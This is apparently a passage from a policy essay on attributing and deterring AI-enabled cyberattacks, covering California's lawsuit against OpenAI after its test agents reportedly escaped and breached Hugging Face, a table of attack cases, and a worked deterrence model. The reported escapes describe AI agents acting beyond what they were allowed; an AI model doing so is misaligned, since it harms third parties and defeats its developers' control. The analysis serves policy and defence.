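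Punishment can still influence the developer. Suppose that a precaution costs the developer *c* and reduces the chance of a harmful escape from *e*₁ to *e*₂. Let *p* be the chance that somebody traces an escape to the developer, and *D* the loss the developer would then suffer. If it considers only its own costs, the developer will take the precaution if

*c* < (*e*₁ − *e*₂) × *p* × *D*

Suppose *D* is 100 and the precaution reduces the chance of an escape from 10 to 2 per cent. The developer will spend up to 4 units on the precaution if investigators trace half of all escapes, and up to 8 if they trace every escape. Attribution therefore gives developers a reason to be careful even when nobody ordered the attack.

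The threat can also encourage a developer to stay silent, as it can a state that loses nuclear material. Suppose a developer would lose 40 units by admitting an escape, and 100 if it hid the escape and somebody found out. If it cared only about its own losses, it would stay silent when it thought the chance of exposure was below 40 per cent. Investigators can make exposure more likely by keeping good records.

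### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. It also accuses the company of ignoring or missing warning signs and misleading the public about its safety practices. No court has ruled on these claims.

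The case doesn't depend on finding a person who ordered the attack. California is suing under a law against unfair business practices and under public nuisance law, which covers harm to rights that a whole community shares. It wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

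The fines alone may be too small to deter a company of OpenAI's size. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) says the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. OpenAI told investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents. If the court counted 80 incidents and treated each as one violation by each entity, the fines would total $400,000, about what Wijk and colleagues estimate they spent on computing for their investigation. The court could count violations differently, and an order that slowed OpenAI's research might cost the company far more.

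OpenAI's openness helped California make its case, since the complaint relies partly on the company's own admissions. But the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents. Wijk and colleagues say they tried to avoid discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators in future. If developers conclude that openness mainly leads to lawsuits, they may be less willing to invite them.

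It is too early to say whether the lawsuit will make developers more careful. OpenAI had already tightened its security in July, which slowed its research somewhat. Legal risk, embarrassment or concern about safety may have contributed to that decision.

This kind of accountability is easier when there are only a few developers. If agents escape from a test that someone other than the developer is running on a downloaded model, the person responsible may be one of thousands and may have little money to pay for the damage.

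### Criminal charges

Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the case with the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control and disabled thousands of computers. A jury convicted its author, Robert Morris. An appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he had meant to access the computers, not that he had meant to damage them.

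Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's machines. Prosecutors would find it harder to show that anybody at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers. Delangue said he believed there was no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to the police.

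Deliberate misuse of AI has led to criminal charges. In November 2026, American authorities accused three men of using deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, to pose as chief executives and lawyers and cheat businesses out of $129 million (Kapko, 2026, *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*). Such fraud also leaves bank records, so prosecutors may not need an AI provider's logs.

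No prosecution for an AI-enabled cyberattack seems to have publicly relied on such logs. They may still have helped investigators, since the evidence that first leads police to a suspect does not always appear in court. At trial, the defence could argue that somebody had stolen the account.

### The cases compared

A dash marks a question that the evidence described above does not answer.

| Case | Model | Operator | Sponsor | Consequence |
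|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Claude | A group, with no individuals named | Chinese state, according to Anthropic | Accounts banned, victims warned |
| Mexican government, disclosed February 2026 | Two AI platforms | One person | No state identified | – |
| Taiwanese government, July 2026 | Unknown | – | – | – |
| TeamT5's findings, August 2026 | DeepSeek and other open-weight models, often unknown in a given attack | Several known groups | Chinese state links | – |
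| Hugging Face, July 2026 | An unreleased OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI ran the test, but no person directed the attack | None | Unreleased model shut down, California lawsuit |
| Accidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, 2026 | Each company's own | Each company, unintentionally | None | Public disclosure |

The table cannot show how often investigators identify AI-enabled attackers, because it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed or that victims kept quiet about. It also leaves out attacks that investigators could not attribute and so never described, or did not recognise as the work of AI. Accidents are probably overrepresented, because a developer that discovers one can explain what happened, while a successful spy has reason to stay silent. The record of accidents is also incomplete. According to the complaint, OpenAI had made public only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged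 to California's investigators.

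## Restricted access and wide diffusion compared in a worked model

Nobody has observed the same dangerous capability under both restricted access and wide diffusion, so the historical cases do not directly show how much difference access makes. A small model can show how much each argument would matter under stated assumptions. The inputs are illustrative, and the comparisons between results matter more than the individual results.

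### The assumptions

Suppose that *N* capable actors each have one chance to attack. The model assumes that:

- An actor's gain from attacking is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.
- Punishment costs an attacker 1, so an actor who was certain of punishment would never attack, and one who was certain of escaping always would.
- All the actors are equally likely suspects, and the evidence has the same likelihood ratio, *L*, whoever attacked. The victim's confidence that it has the right attacker is then *L*/(*L* + *N* − 1), as in the suspect-pool calculation.
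- The victim punishes an identified attacker with probability *s*.
- Punishment follows confidence smoothly, so half the confidence means half the chance of punishment.
- Mistakes cost nothing. The victim loses nothing by punishing an innocent actor, and actors who hold back do not expect punishment.
- Every attack does the same damage.
- Actors know all these numbers and decide independently. This leaves out the way attackers hide behind one another in the model of Baliga and colleagues.

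An attacker's chance of punishment is

*q* = *s* × *L*/(*L* + *N* − 1)

An actor attacks if its gain is greater than *q*, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. The expected number of attacks is therefore

*N* × (1 − *q*)

When *L* = 100 and *s* = 0.8, the victim's confidence with five actors is 100/104, or 96 per cent, and *q* is 0.77. Each actor attacks with probability 0.23, so the expected number of attacks is about 1.2. With a thousand actors, the victim's confidence is 9 per cent, *q* is 0.07, and the expected number of attacks is about 927.

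| Case | Actors | *s* | *L* | Chance that each attacks | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | 5 | 0.8 | 100 | 23% | 1.2 |
| Wide diffusion | 1,000 | 0.8 | 100 | 93% | 927 |
| Restricted access, rare punishment | 5 | 0.1 | 100 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Wide diffusion, good provider records | 1,000 | 0.8 | 100,000 | 21% | 208 |
| Restricted access, unsuspected leak | 5 known, 20 unknown | 0.8 | 100 | 23% if known, 100% if unknown | 21 |
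| Restricted access, suspected leak | 25 | 0.8 | 100 | 35% | 9 |

### Numbers and anonymity

Wide diffusion produces about 800 times as many attacks as restricted access, because there are 200 times as many actors and each is about 4 times as likely to attack (93 per cent compared with 23 per cent).

The factor of 200 would apply even if nobody feared punishment. Only the factor of 4 comes from anonymity, and it cannot grow much larger, because an actor's probability of attacking cannot exceed 1. Each of the five already attacks with probability 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance of punishment in the small pool. Anonymity can therefore multiply that probability by at most 1/(1 − *q*), which here is 1/0.23, or about 4.3.

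A factor of 4 is still a lot when there are many actors. A thousand actors as cautious as the five would make about 231 attacks, and anonymity adds almost 700 more.

Deterrence also becomes weak long before the pool reaches 1,000 actors. Each actor attacks with probability 0.60 in a pool of 100 and 0.87 in a pool of 500. Cutting the pool from 1,000 to 500 would more than halve the number of attacks, but almost entirely because fewer actors could attack. Restrictions strengthen deterrence substantially only when they leave very few actors with access.

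The limit of 4.3 depends on the assumed gains. Since gains can be as high as 1 and *s* is 0.8, a fifth of actors would attack even if the victim always identified them. If gains ranged only from 0 to 0.7, none of the five would attack, because each would face a 77 per cent chance of punishment. A thousand actors with that range of gains would still make about 896 attacks. Under restricted access, deterrence would then prevent every attack by the actors who kept the capability.

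### Better evidence and rarer punishment

If provider records raise *L* to 100,000 for all thousand actors, expected attacks fall from 927 to 208, and each actor becomes slightly less likely to attack than one of the original five. Good evidence can therefore restore deterrence in a large pool, as supporters of better records argue. But the expected number of attacks is still about 180 times as high as with five actors, and even perfect evidence would leave 200, because a fifth of the actors would gain enough from attacking to accept the risk.

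The improvement also requires attackers to use services that keep records. If half of the thousand ran open-weight models on their own machines and left evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 100, there would be about 568 attacks. If all of them could switch to open-weight models without losing capability, the records would make no difference.

Evidence could also get worse, as Murphy and Stone expect. If *L* falls from 100 to 10, the five actors make about 2.1 attacks instead of 1.2, and the thousand make 992 instead of 927. Weaker evidence increases attacks proportionally more in the small pool because deterrence was already weak in the large one.

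A short list of suspects and good evidence deter few attacks if punishment is rare. With *s* = 0.1, five actors make about 4.5 attacks out of a possible five, and perfect evidence would leave the figure at 4.5. Restricted access still leads to fewer attacks than wide diffusion, but almost entirely because there are fewer actors. Each of a thousand actors would be only 1.1 times as likely to attack as each of the five. For government hackers, *s* = 0.1 may be more realistic than *s* = 0.8, given the 6 per cent arrest rate in Hinck and Maurer's cases.

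### Leaks

If twenty further actors secretly obtain copies of the restricted model and investigators do not suspect them, they face no chance of punishment and all of them attack. Together with the five known holders, they make about 21 expected attacks. Each unsuspected holder adds almost as many expected attacks as the five known holders combined.

If investigators know about the leak and include all twenty as suspects, the total falls to about 9 attacks, because the twenty make about 7 instead of 20. The original five make 1.8 attacks between them, up from 1.2, because investigators now have to use the evidence to tell them apart from twenty others.

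A secret leak can therefore do more harm than deliberately giving the capability to additional known actors. Five known holders and twenty unsuspected ones carry out about as many attacks as 47 known holders. Restricted access with this leak is still far safer than wide diffusion to a thousand actors, but may be worse than a slightly wider licensing scheme that prevented the leak.

Investigators could also make the opposite mistake and suspect twenty extra holders who do not exist. The five real holders would then make 1.8 attacks instead of 1.2, an increase of about 0.6, whereas overlooking a real leak adds about 12.3 attacks. If the victim must either suspect all twenty or ignore them, suspecting them leads to fewer attacks whenever the chance of a leak is above about 5 per cent.

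In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) proves a related result about whether to strike a rival. A choice that is best when the list of players is complete may not be best if there is an even chance that an unlisted player will act.

### Actors with no wish to attack

The model overestimates the number of attacks because most people who could attack do not want to. Suppose only ten of the thousand want to. If investigators cannot tell who they are, each of the ten still attacks with 93 per cent probability, which gives about 9.3 expected attacks. If investigators can rule out everyone else, the suspect pool shrinks to ten, and expected attacks fall to about 2.7.

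If only five actors keep the capability and all five are among the ten would-be attackers, perhaps because they are rival intelligence services, expected attacks are still about 1.2. The restriction prevents a little over half of the attacks, although it removes 99.5 per cent of the capable actors. If the five are instead a random selection from the thousand, they include 0.05 would-be attackers on average, and expected attacks fall to about 0.01.

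### Unequal damage

Actors also differ in how much harm they can do. Suppose an attack by one of the original five, perhaps a government, causes 100 units of damage, while an attack by any of the other 995 causes 1 unit. Expected damage is then about 115 units under restricted access and about 1,386 units under wide diffusion. Wide diffusion therefore leads to 800 times as many attacks but 12 times as much damage.

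Anonymity also now matters more than the number of actors. If everyone attacked, the newcomers would raise the damage from 500 units to 1,495, a factor of about 3, while anonymity still contributes a factor of 4. This is because the most dangerous actors had the capability all along, and diffusion makes them harder to identify. Of the model's results, this one best supports Rosen's argument that the spread of a weapon weakens deterrence of the states that already have it.

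Published estimates suggest that restrictions work much better against unskilled attackers than against states. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimated the annual harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks if a model as capable as Mythos Preview were available in different ways. For each type of attacker, they multiplied the harm under public access by an exposure factor:

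exposure = access × capability × throughput × detection failure + leakage

Access measures how easily the attackers can reach the model, capability measures how much of its skill they can use, and throughput measures how heavily they can use it. Detection failure is the chance that the provider misses the misuse. Leakage adds the exposure that remains through other routes.

The central estimate was $67.9 billion a year if the public could use the model through its developer's service, and twice that if anyone could download it. Limiting the service to vetted users cut the estimate to $0.32 billion. Under vetting, the least skilled attackers had 0.1 per cent of the exposure they had under public access, while the most capable states still had 9 per cent, because a state can pose as a legitimate customer.

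Under public access, the two least skilled of the model's five types of attacker cause 73 per cent of the harm. With vetting, their share falls to about 45 per cent, and more skilled attackers cause most of the harm that remains. These attackers are also more likely to use front companies, insiders or stolen accounts.

These results do not test deterrence, because the calculation has no term for fear of punishment. The exposure factors are assumptions, not measurements. Anterola and colleagues are most confident that unrestricted public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. They regard the figure for vetted users as a target for auditors to check.

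### The cost of blaming the wrong actor

The model assumes that the chance of punishment rises smoothly with the victim's confidence, which is unrealistic when mistakes have serious consequences. With a thousand suspects, the victim is only 9 per cent confident, but the attacker still has a 7 per cent chance of being punished. A government that acted on such weak evidence would usually punish someone innocent.

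Suppose instead that the victim punishes only if it is at least 95 per cent confident. When it is that confident, the chance of punishment follows the same formula as before. Five actors still make about 1.2 attacks and six make about 1.4. With seven, the victim's confidence drops to 94 per cent, so it punishes no one and all seven attack.

Under this rule, a single additional holder can make deterrence fail. Deterrence can also fail when there are few suspects. If *L* were 50 instead of 100, the victim would be only 93 per cent confident with five suspects, and all five would attack. A real threshold would probably be less sharp, because it varies with the response and attackers can only guess at it.

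### Attackers who do not fear punishment

Some attackers will ignore any threat. If one actor in five attacks regardless, five actors make about 1.9 attacks and a thousand make about 942. Anonymity then multiplies attacks per actor by about 2.4 instead of 4, because actors who ignore threats attack whether or not they expect to be identified.

Terrorists are the usual example of actors who cannot be deterred. Trager and Zagorcheva (2006), in *Deterring Terrorism*, describe three common reasons for this view: terrorists are irrational, they value their political aims above anything a state could threaten, and they are impossible to find. In the worked model, the second reason corresponds to a gain greater than 1 and the third to a very low *L*.

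Trager and Zagorcheva reject the general conclusion, because many of the groups and supporters around the most dangerous terrorists have something to lose. They thought threats could stop the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist movement in the Philippines, from cooperating with al-Qaeda, and might even persuade it to provide intelligence. Using force against several groups at once could instead encourage cooperation by giving them a common interest. Their argument is compatible with Morgan's *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence*, which stresses how hard it is to deter deeply motivated terrorists themselves.

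The model can include a supplier. Suppose a group with no fear of punishment needs a copy of a restricted AI model, and a supplier faces the same possible gains and the same chance of punishment as an attacker. Each of the five holders would have a 23 per cent chance of agreeing to help, compared with 93 per cent for each holder if there were a thousand. If the group could approach all five, the chance that at least one would agree would rise to 73 per cent.

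The lower figure better fits the situation Lieber and Press describe, in which few terrorist groups have more than one state sponsor. The higher one would apply to a group that could buy from strangers. If an open-weight model were good enough for the attack, the group would not need a supplier.

Another proposal is to punish carelessness, as *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) recommends for states whose nuclear material terrorists use. In the worked model, threatening to punish careless AI developers would help by reducing the number of leaked copies. But if the threat also led developers to hide thefts, more of the copies that still leaked would be held by actors nobody suspects, who always attack in the model.

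### Inputs that evidence can and cannot supply

Some parts of *N* are easier to estimate from evidence than others. Governments can count the developers of leading models and test which open-weight models can carry out a given attack. Estimating how many people could use those models successfully is much harder. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity specialists how AI would change the risk from one kind of attack. The specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities of success. The worked model is therefore most sensitive to an input on which specialists disagree widely.

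Records of arrests and sanctions give a rough idea of *s*, but the figures vary with the kind of attacker. The records also cover only suspects whom governments have named, and they do not show how much a sanction hurts an intelligence agency compared with what it gained from the attack.

Researchers could estimate *L* for some clues by counting how many unrelated groups use a particular hacking tool, or by staging attacks in which the organisers know who is responsible but the investigators do not. Neither method would work for a rare piece of intelligence, such as an intercepted order.

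Criminals' gains are partly visible in ransom payments and stolen money. A government's gains from espionage or sabotage are mostly a matter of judgement, and nobody can observe what actors who decided not to attack would have gained. The limit on the effect of anonymity depends heavily on these gains.

Some routes for leaks can be measured. Anterola and colleagues want independent audits of how often identity checks accept impostors, how often attackers take over accounts, and how well companies protect their models' files. Such audits could replace many of their assumptions, although even a well-studied input can remain uncertain. For example, they had two estimates of the chance that one kind of AI-assisted intrusion succeeds. Tests of a model gave 60 per cent, and multiplying the chances of success at each stage gave 8 per cent.

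The number of unsuspected holders is the hardest input to estimate. An audit can find weaknesses that would have allowed a theft, but it may not reveal whether anyone exploited them.
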